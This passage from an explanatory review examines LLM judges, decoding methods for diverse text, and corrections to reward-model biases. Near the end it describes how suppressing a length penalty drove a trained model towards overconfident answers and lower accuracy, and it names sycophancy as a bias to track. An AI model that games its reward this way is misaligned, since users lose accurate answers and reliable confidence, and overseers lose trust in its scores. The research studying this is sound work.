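A judge that overrates AI stories could still rank human stories sensibly. Tutone and colleagues checked this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the human stories, τ between the judge's and the readers' rankings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The results for effectiveness, novelty and usefulness weren't statistically significant either.

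With so few ratings per story, even an ideal judge's correlation with them would be well below 1. If any two readers' marks for the same story correlated at 0.3, a judge that knew the average opinion of all readers exactly would have a correlation of about 0.7 with the collected ratings, or a τ of about 0.5. Unless readers hardly agree about what is surprising, noise alone doesn't explain a τ of 0.01. The automatic judge also gave most human stories close to full marks for surprise, so its scores could do little to rank them.

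The judge's creativity marks seem to measure something different from the readers' marks. Readers' marks for overall creativity correlated most strongly with their marks for qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value. The judge's creativity marks correlated most strongly with elaboration, meaning richness of detail, and did not correlate with its marks for surprise.

### Perplexity as a creativity score

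Some researchers measure creativity by perplexity instead of using a judge, on the theory that creative writing is harder for a model to predict. The judge's marks fell as perplexity rose on all 11 dimensions, but they should have risen if the theory were right and the judge could recognise creativity. The negative correlation was weak for surprise and creativity and moderate for novelty and originality, even though the definition of originality included avoiding clichés.

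Readers also tended to give slightly higher marks to more predictable stories. Their marks had rank correlations with perplexity of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration, using perplexities from a smaller Llama base model for this comparison. These effects are small, and a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. But they rule out the simple explanation that people rate unpredictable stories higher and the judge doesn't.

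Combining human and AI stories also makes the judge's correlations hard to interpret. The AI stories were probably more predictable on average, so a judge that scored them higher for any reason would appear to reward predictability. Among the AI stories, the judge's scores rose very slightly with perplexity, but the scores varied so little that this is almost no evidence. Among the human stories, both the judge's and the readers' scores tended to fall as perplexity rose.

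Neither end of the perplexity scale can serve as a creativity score, since repetitive loops score very low and words in random order very high. The scale also gives little weight to the kind of surprise readers enjoy, because it averages over every token. Imagine a 300-token story whose last word reveals that the narrator is dead:

| Change to the story | Extra surprise | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
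| The last word has a probability of 1 in 1,000, when the average token costs 2.5 nats | 4.4 nats on one token | +1.5% |
| Rarer synonyms replace 30 ordinary words | 3 nats on each of 30 tokens | +35% |

Swapping this story's common words for rarer synonyms would raise its score far more than its twist does, and a typing error might raise it as much as the twist does. Aiming for a middle score, in line with the expected-information hypothesis, would screen out repetitive loops and gibberish but not a stale plot told in lively words.

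Other automatic measures did no better. The Creativity Index gives higher scores to texts that contain fewer runs of five or more words already found in a web collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens. Its correlation with readers' creativity marks was 0.07. A sequence of words can be new without expressing a new idea. The strongest positive correlation for any automatic measure was 0.29, between how repetitive a story's sentence structures were and readers' marks for elaboration.

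### Does a preference for AI text come from predictability?

The AI stories differed from the Reddit stories in more than predictability. They answered different prompts and kept to a limit of 200 to 500 words, and the judge found them more fluent. Any of these differences could have raised their marks. The correlation within the human stories is better evidence about predictability, because it doesn't compare people with models. But readers also gave lower marks to human stories with higher perplexity, so some of the less predictable stories may have been worse.

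Model judges don't always prefer AI text, either. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of these, including a sonnet and a version in Cockney. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two passages better matched each style. Some were given no authorship labels, some correct labels, and some swapped labels.

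| Labels | People chose GPT-4's version | Models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models showed no preference for AI text, while people leaned slightly towards it. Adding labels changed the models' choices by 34 percentage points and people's by 14. Predictable wording can't explain these changes, because the passages stayed the same. The effect also appeared with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame wasn't the only reason.

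The unlabelled result doesn't rule out that judges are biased towards predictable text, because Haverals and Martin didn't compare passages by perplexity. Queneau's book may have been in the models' training data, which would make even its oddest passages fairly predictable to them. The task was also easier in one respect than judging original fiction, because a judge who sees a request for Cockney knows which departure from ordinary prose to look for and doesn't have to decide whether an unexpected one was worth making.

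### Typical images that are wrong

Nobody can prove that a conventional story deserved a lower mark, but an image can plainly fail to match a request. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) builds a test on such mismatches. It draws on Eleanor Rosch's psychology research from the 1970s, which showed that people see some members of a category as more central than others, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin.

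One request is for an image of an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The incorrect image shows a cat, a much more typical animal, but the branch is wrong. An evaluator passes if it scores the cockroach image higher. The full set has 45,400 image pairs covering animals, objects and people. For people, "typical" means fitting a social stereotype, such as one about which groups are wealthy.

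The table shows pass rates on 900 pairs that human annotators also judged. CLIPScore compares numerical representations of the image and the text. PickScore and ImageReward learned from people's choices between images, and VQAScore uses a model's answer to a question about whether the image matches the text. The last two entries in the table are general-purpose models acting as judges.

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
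|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 38% | 32% |

An evaluator whose scores depended on neither the branch nor how typical the animal was would pass about half the time. CLIPScore passed only a quarter of the animal pairs, so something about the typical images must have raised their scores. Image quality probably wasn't the reason, because the two sets of images scored almost the same on automatic measures of quality.

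GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it rated each image separately on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures. If it gave both images the same mark in 40% of pairs and the correct one a higher mark in 54%, it would have been right in 90% of the pairs it scored differently. A pass rate near 50% could therefore come from ties on a coarse scale rather than a bias towards cats. Qwen3-VL-4B's low scores could also include many ties.

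Roy and colleagues also trained an evaluator, ProtoScore, on about 12,000 similar pairs. It got 91–98% of the test right, more than the human majority did. But the correct image in these pairs is always the less typical one, so a model could do well by simply preferring unusual images, the opposite bias. ProtoScore also beat the other metrics on Winoground, a separate test of matching images to captions, so it probably learned more than a preference for unusual images.

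Prototypicality, or how central something is to a category, is related to typicality as defined here but differs from it. Nobody measured how probable the images were under a model. The experiment shows that evaluators can reward familiar images over correct ones, but not that they do so because the familiar images are more predictable.

### Judging research proposals

Originality matters in research too, and there is no answer key for grading a new proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about which AI safety research proposals are better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

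The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of pairs, and the worst on 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed, the highest score would probably have been about 60%. Fable 5 may have done better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. The gap between models and people is also uncertain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without those pairs Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%.

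Baig and colleagues identify two main causes of the models' poor results, neither of which is typicality. One is sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the proposals changed the probability that Fable 5 gave each one by an average of 4 percentage points. For the least consistent model, the average change was 25 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate.

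The other cause is that the models paid too much attention to the question that prompted a proposal. They were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but 42% of their explanations relied on this when two proposals shared a question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, but on 31% of the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across five models. This is a gain of only about three pairs per model, but it is consistent with the explanation.

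Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. They compared the answers with the researchers' choices and with each model's own choices, but didn't measure perplexity.

| Model's rating of | Correlation with researchers' choices | Correlation with the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.36 to +0.51 | −0.22 to +0.12 |
| Importance | +0.07 to +0.23 | +0.56 to +0.83 |

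The researchers tended to choose the proposals that the models rated as more novel. The models' novelty ratings therefore captured something the researchers valued, but novelty carried little weight in the models' own choices. This differs from a preference for familiar ideas, which would have produced clearly negative correlations in the first row of the last column. A general preference for AI text can't explain the errors either, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair.

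The researchers' choices are also an uncertain measure of quality. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, and 17% of their disagreements happened because someone had misread a proposal. A model could fail this test by choosing an unusual idea that would have worked.

Experiments can settle that question for some ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It wasn't among the 19 models in *TASTE*, which also tests a different skill, because models there judge a plan that nobody has carried out, whereas in *TasteVal* they are given the problem and can learn from each result.

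## Which ways of generating text avoid the problem?

Even a perfect judge can only choose among the texts that a model produces. Researchers have tried to improve those texts by changing the method of picking tokens, the method of choosing among finished texts, the prompt and the model's training. These remedies address different faults, so a method that prevents gibberish may not stop a model from telling everyone the same joke.

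### Cutting off improbable tokens

Purely random sampling avoids most loops but often produces incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability. If bad tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, about 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one. Each bad token also becomes part of the context for everything that follows it.

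Truncation methods remove some tokens, rescale the probabilities of the rest and draw from those. They differ in which tokens they keep:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, works down the ranking until the kept tokens have a total probability of at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.
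- Locally typical sampling ranks tokens by how close their surprise (negative log-probability) is to the entropy, the average surprise the model expects at that step. It keeps the closest ones until their total probability reaches a set level.

Suppose a model has to continue "In her pocket she found a" and has only six options. The entropy is 1.51 nats.

| Next word | Probability | Surprise | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.2 | Locally typical, 0.3 |
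|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | 0.45 | 0.80 | kept | kept | kept | – |
| coin | 0.20 | 1.61 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| letter | 0.14 | 1.97 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| ring | 0.10 | 2.30 | – | kept | kept | – |
| the | 0.06 | 2.81 | – | kept | – | – |
| frog | 0.05 | 3.00 | – | – | – | – |

Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens however confident the model is. After "Once upon a", a model may give "time" a probability of 0.98, and top-k with k = 3 would still keep two bad options. Nucleus sampling and min-p would keep only "time". By tuning p, Holtzman and colleagues got the perplexity of nucleus-sampled text closer to that of human text than they could with any other method they tried. Nucleus sampling also did best on a measure combining human-rated quality with diversity. Both results are for GPT-2.

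Locally typical sampling is the only one of the four that can drop the most probable token. Meister and colleagues published it in 2023, applying their expected-information hypothesis one token at a time. They reported competitive quality on stories and summaries, with less repetition. Dropping "key" may make a story livelier, but in a calculation the most probable next step is often the right one. At a setting of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the method would keep "key", "coin", "letter" and "ring", the same words min-p keeps.

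### Why a cutoff can work

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a high enough cutoff removes every impossible token. Let pᵢ be the true probability of token i and qᵢ the model's. Suppose the model never gives a token less than a fraction c of its true probability, so that qⱼ ≥ c × pⱼ for every token j. Since the model's probabilities sum to one,

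qᵢ = 1 − (sum of the other q's) ≤ 1 − c × (1 − pᵢ)

An impossible token has pᵢ = 0, so its qᵢ can't exceed 1 − c. Any token above that level must be possible. With c = 0.92, the cutoff is 0.08, which removes the ungrammatical "the" from the example. It also removes "frog", which is unusual but fine.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because c has to hold for every token in the vocabulary. If a model gives a single rare word half its true probability, c is at most 0.5, and a cutoff of 0.5 would remove every token in the example. The theorem therefore shows how truncation can work, but not that the usual settings are safe.

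No cutoff based on probability can keep "frog" while dropping "the". Finlayson and colleagues tried to get around this by using the model's final layer to identify tokens whose probability might come from a known type of error. In pilot studies, their method beat ordinary truncation on open-ended text when decoding was close to greedy.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p in 2024, reported that it gave better quality and diversity than older methods, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They reanalysed the human ratings, including some that the original analysis had left out, and found no advantage in quality or diversity. Min-p's lead on benchmarks also disappeared when they controlled for the number of settings tested for each method. Without this control, a method tested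 with 20 settings will tend to beat one tested with five by luck alone, because only the best result for each is compared.

A later comparison also gives little support to min-p. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tuned each method's temperature and cutoff to get the most diverse output that was still at least 80% valid. Diversity of meaning was 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both nucleus sampling and sampling with no cutoff. The spread around each figure was above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain.

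They also tested a filter that allowed only tokens labeled as good. To label a token, they let the model finish the text from there and had a judge model rate the result. Applying this filter for the first two steps and sampling normally afterwards raised diversity to 0.40. The models could therefore produce more good alternatives than the cutoffs allowed. The cutoffs excluded some of them because good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. These losses compound, so a cutoff that leaves 90% of the good continuations reachable at each of 20 steps leaves only 12% of the good texts reachable.

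Truncation reduces incoherence, but it does little to vary the output of a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer. GPT-5.5 seems to do this when asked for a random city, since it repeatedly names Valparaíso. Raising the temperature moves some of that probability to other tokens, but much of it goes to bad ones.

### Choosing the most central text

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses among finished texts:

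1. Draw N texts from the model at random.
2. Measure how similar each text is to each of the others, for example by the words they share or with a trained metric.
3. Return the text with the highest average similarity.

The name comes from decision theory. The method treats each sample as a possible right answer and picks the text that would be least wrong on average.

Scoring each sample by its average similarity to the others helps when probability is split among many good texts. Suppose a translation model gives the empty output a probability of 10% and each of 90 good translations 1%. The empty output is the mode, but in ten samples it will appear about once, alongside nine good translations that share much of their wording. If the similarity between any two of those translations is 0.6, each scores 8 × 0.6 / 9 = 0.53, while the empty output scores 0 because it shares no words with them.

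In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), Freitag, Grangier and colleagues used a trained metric to measure similarity between sampled translations. Human evaluators rated the chosen translations significantly higher than those from beam search, although the translation model gave the chosen ones much lower probabilities. The method takes a lot of computation, since 100 samples require 9,900 comparisons if the metric depends on the order of the two texts. It can also select translations that the metric scores too highly, so a different metric or human readers are needed to check the results.

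Minimum Bayes risk decoding still favors typicality, because it selects the output most like the others instead of the most predictable one. This works when good outputs resemble one another and bad ones differ, as with translations. Majority voting is a special case in which two solutions count as similar only if they reach the same answer, so it can select a wrong answer when many solutions share a misconception. Minimum Bayes risk decoding is likely to make stories worse. If half of a model's stories feature a lighthouse, the story it selects will probably have one.

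### Subtracting what is generic

Early chatbots answered almost anything with "I don't know", which is a plausible reply to many messages. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues used mutual information to penalise replies that are common everywhere:

score = log P(reply | message) − λ × log P(reply)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. These invented probabilities are for replies to "Where are the car keys?"

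| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability in general | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| On the hook by the door. | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Keys hook keys the. | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹³ | 9.2 | −5.8 |

The useful reply scores higher than the dull one under both settings. With the full penalty, though, the gibberish scores highest, because it is even rarer in general than it is after this message.

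Contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to two models. It scores each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one. Small models are more prone to repetition and generic text, so the subtraction penalises tokens to which the small model assigns too much probability. To keep out gibberish, the method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model, which is the min-p rule.

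In the pocket example, suppose a small model gives "key" a probability of 0.55, "the" 0.08 and "frog" 0.01. Their scores are then −0.20, −0.29 and 1.61, so "frog" scores highest. The method can separate "frog" from "the" because the small model adds information that a cutoff lacks. But the small model is sometimes right, so the method may also favour a word that is merely distinctive.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues reported that people preferred text from contrastive decoding to text from nucleus sampling for encyclopedia, news and story writing. Their version makes a single text less generic, but it searches for the highest-scoring text, so every user who enters the same prompt gets the same one.

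### Asking for answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before a request for a joke about coffee. The user, or a program, can then draw one of the five. In a variant, the user asks only for responses below a stated probability, such as 0.01, and lower limits produced more diverse output in tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests don't always work. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their small model for improbable stories, the results were no less predictable.

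If preference training pushes a model towards its most typical response, a request for one joke would produce a single well-worn joke. A request for five would produce a list, which has some variety even if the model always gives the same one. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical response to a request for probabilities is a distribution close to the one learned in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities and averaged ten replies. The averaged probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

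A model writes its stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer. In the paper's example, the joke about mugged coffee that the model kept telling is missing from the list of jokes with probabilities, and the five stated probabilities add up to 62%.

The main result is a 1.6- to 2.1-fold increase in diversity over direct requests. The table also includes results for a plain request for a list. The first three columns of numbers are automatic scores out of 100, averaged over models. The last column gives people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different two outputs were.

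| Task | Direct | List | List with probabilities | Human ratings, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90, 2.07, 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74, 2.76, 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83, 2.93, 3.01 |

Simply asking for a list accounted for 59–89% of the gain in the automatic scores. But in the human ratings, the probabilities accounted for most of the gain on poems and nearly all of it on stories.

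People rated only diversity, so the paper's claim of a 25.7% improvement in "human evaluation scores" refers to diversity. A model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored quality. Compared with direct requests, the basic prompt lowered quality scores by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones, and a plain list lowered them by 2.2 and 1.1. When the prompt also asked the model to think step by step, quality hardly changed for smaller models and rose by 1.6 points for larger ones.

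Results with verbalized sampling show that much of the variety survives post-training. After preference training, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model kept about two-thirds of its base model's diversity on poems with this method, compared with less than a quarter with direct requests.

### Is a plain list just as good?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest total possible for that number of answers. For simple questions, such as naming the days of the week, it is the share of the correct answers that appear. A reward model scored quality on the open-ended questions.

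These are the results for 50 answers per question. The last two columns use the original verbalized-sampling instructions, with and without the part about probabilities.

| Model and questions | Plain list | Plain list with probabilities | Original instructions | Original without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
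| GPT-4o, simple | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| Llama 8B, simple | 88.6% | 89.8% | 79.2% | 72.0% |

How the prompt asked for a list usually mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities clearly helped in one case, when Llama answered simple questions with the original instructions, and clearly hurt GPT-4o with the plain list. Both models are old, and Zhang and colleagues found larger gains with more capable models, so results could differ for newer ones.

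Probabilities may still be useful when the aim is to match real frequencies, because a list of possible answers doesn't show how common each one is. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling reproduced the spread of human donations about as well as a small model fine-tuned on human dialogues.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that no single model gave the best set of answers to every open-ended question. Coverage was 23.8% with the best single model and 33.0% when they chose the best model for each question with hindsight. A trained selector, which had to choose before seeing any answers, reached 26.3%.

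### Training for variety

Prompts can only draw out variety that remains in the model after training. Several methods from 2026 are designed to preserve or add variety during training.

Springer and colleagues address the narrow range of fine-tuning examples with annotation-anchored training. They add short tags for features such as topic, location and characters to the pretraining documents, so the model learns to write tags before text. During fine-tuning, the model sees tags with each example but gets almost no training on predicting them. It learns to respond well to given tags, while the way it chooses tags stays largely as it was after pretraining. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" and then a story that fits them.

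The stories' diversity, measured as average entropy over features such as setting and genre, was 8.56 for an ordinary base model with 2.5 billion parameters. It fell to 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning but was 8.30 with the new method, recovering about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on standard tests was nearly the same, at 62.3% and 62.4%. When a model judged the stories, the new method gave more diversity at a given level of quality.

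The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the pretraining data and train the model from scratch. When Springer and colleagues applied only the fine-tuning part to an ordinary one-billion-parameter model, diversity reached 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning and 7.67 for the full method. Nobody has shown that the result holds above 2.5 billion parameters.

A finished model can use the method of Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They fine-tune it on several good answers to each prompt, chosen to be as different as possible. Each time the model sees a prompt, they add a little random noise to its internal representation of certain formatting tokens. The aim is for the model to use the noise to select one of the answers, so that new noise at generation time leads to a different answer. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on story prompts, with quality scored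 out of 100 by model judges:

| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM with noise in training only | 37.7 | 45.4 |
| Full PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Nearly all the added diversity appeared without the noise, so it came mostly from varied training answers. The noise added only 1.3 points of diversity but 9.2 points of quality. It isn't obvious why noise used to choose among answers should make them so much better, and no human readers checked the scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could meet their training objective while ignoring the noise. They needed eight teacher models to write the story examples, and tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters.

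*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead changes the reward in reinforcement learning. Its method, MoDA, has one model answer each prompt six times, under the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". An answer earns a diversity reward only if a reward model scores it above a threshold, which depends on the scores of the original model's answers to the same prompt. The size of the diversity reward depends on how far the answer's meaning is from the closest of the other five. Without a role, the model gives an ordinary single answer.

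Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B named 18. Diversity on a set of open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven standard tests, without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

Quality sometimes fell. On NoveltyBench, which asks for varied answers, quality rose in two of four settings and fell in the other two. With Qwen3-8B's thinking switched on, diversity there tripled but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When asked for new research ideas, the same model without thinking gained little diversity and lost some quality. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, accuracy collapsed whenever the model used its roles.

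The measure can miss similarities between answers and how well they fit the request. In one example, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and two classics. These answers are more varied, but four of the titles contain "night", and some of the books fit the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

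### More variety or better answers?

Suppose 5% of a model's stories are excellent. Among 30 independent stories, there is a 79% chance that at least one is excellent. If the model instead produces one story and repeats it 30 times, the chance is still 5%. But a user who picks one of the 30 independent stories at random also has only a 5% chance of getting an excellent one.

Lists can even lower that chance. When Liu, Xu and colleagues asked 18 models for one answer at a time, the models gave an average of 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 4.9 out of 10. When asked for all possible answers, they gave an average of 27.8 distinct ones with an average quality of 3.7, and quality declined as each list went on. The open model with the highest coverage was one of the smallest, at one billion parameters. It gave 42.6 distinct answers with an average quality of 3.0, while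 Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 24.2 with an average quality of 5.0. The small model would suit someone who can sort through 50 suggestions, but Claude would be a better choice for someone who wants only one.

Answers to mathematics problems can be checked reliably. Xu and colleagues gave models 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models solved three problems with ordinary fine-tuning and seven with PRISM. An older method that adds noise only during training solved six, just one fewer than PRISM. Scoring this way also requires an answer key. If only one attempt in 64 is right, a majority vote will almost certainly discard it.

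For stories, the benefit of filtering depends on the judge. Suppose 5% of stories are excellent, and a judge approves 60% of those and 40% of the rest. A story chosen at random from the approved ones then has only about a 7% chance of being excellent.

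## Which corrections to reward models and judges hold up?

Most attempts to build a better judge try to remove the influence of a feature that existing judges overrate, which can go too far. In the earlier example of 100 pairs of stories, the more predictable story was better 75 times. Suppose a developer adjusts a judge until it picks the predictable story in exactly half the pairs. The judge no longer favours predictable text overall, but it now picks the unusual story 50 times when that story is better in only 25 pairs. It will get at least 25 pairs wrong, however well it can assess quality. A good correction has to reduce the influence of a feature without making the judge less accurate.

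### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 judge compares a model's answer to each instruction with a baseline model's answer, and the benchmark reports the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that asking the baseline model itself for concise or detailed answers moved its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression:

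P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ)

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The weight φ measures how much length matters. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. Because tanh levels off, each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

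With this adjustment, the same requests for concise or detailed answers moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). Because Arena voters also favor longer answers, the higher correlation suggests that the judge overrated length more than people did, but not that judges should ignore length entirely.

A small example, which ignores difficulty, shows what the adjustment assumes:

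| Questions | Model's answers compared with baseline | Model wins |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Same length | 50% |
| Second half | One standard deviation longer | 70% |

The unadjusted win rate is 60%. The first half implies that θ = 0. In the second half, the log-odds of winning are 0.85 and tanh(1) is 0.76, so φ = 0.85/0.76 = 1.11. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of 50% on every question.

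If the extra length is padding, 50% is the fairer figure. But suppose the second half of the questions is about medicines, and the longer answers warn of dangerous interactions that the baseline leaves out. The judge was right to prefer those answers, and the adjustment has removed a real advantage of 10 points. The lengths and verdicts are the same in both cases, so the regression makes the same adjustment. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they had equal length.

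The method also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If all of a model's answers were one standard deviation longer and it won 70% of the time, the data would fit a strong model with no length effect (θ = 0.85, φ = 0) as well as an average model with a large length effect (θ = 0, φ = 1.11). The length-controlled win rate would be 70% under the first explanation and 50% under the second.

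A developer could exploit the adjustment. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Discouraging large values of φ reduced the adjusted win rate to 12.2%.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

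Developers can also subtract points for length during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this with Llama 3.2 3B and a strong Skywork reward model, using the reward

r − λ × (number of tokens)/100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four training runs at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
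| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 56% | 41% |

The fourth row gives the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these changes and judged the penalty a success.

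The paper's explanation is that a reward model favours several correlated features, and that suppressing one of them redirects training towards the others. It calls this reward bias substitution. For example, reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about ten tokens long, so the length penalty subtracts 0.8 points for it at λ = 8. A model that drops the phrase avoids this penalty and also tends to get a higher score from the reward model.

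The experiment supports this account of the rise in confidence better than it explains the fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may leave out facts or working that help with free-form questions, which would lower accuracy even if confidence stayed the same. The model's tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly, so the pressure didn't spread to every known bias. The training experiment covered only one small model and one reward model.

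### Why a benchmark can miss the damage

Whether a correction causes substitution depends partly on the model that developers train with it. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of extra confidence. If both features are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with correlation ρ, then ideal preference training with β = 1 changes their averages by

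length: 1 + 0.5ρ
confidence: 0.5 + ρ

A correction that removes the reward for length changes these to 0.5ρ and 0.5. Here are the results for two starting models, in standard deviations:

| Starting model | Change in length, before and after correction | Change in confidence, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are less confident (ρ = −0.5) | +0.75, −0.25 | 0, +0.5 |
| Length and confidence are unrelated (ρ = 0) | +1, 0 | +0.5, +0.5 |

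In the first row, the reward for length had been lowering confidence, so removing it makes the trained model more confident. In the second row, the correction doesn't change the trained model's confidence. A benchmark that evaluates a fixed set of answers would give the correction the same score in both cases, because the reward model is the same.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this. No score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. To tell these apart, developers have to use the corrected reward to train a model or choose among its answers, and then measure the quality and other features of the resulting answers. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter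 users). It surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

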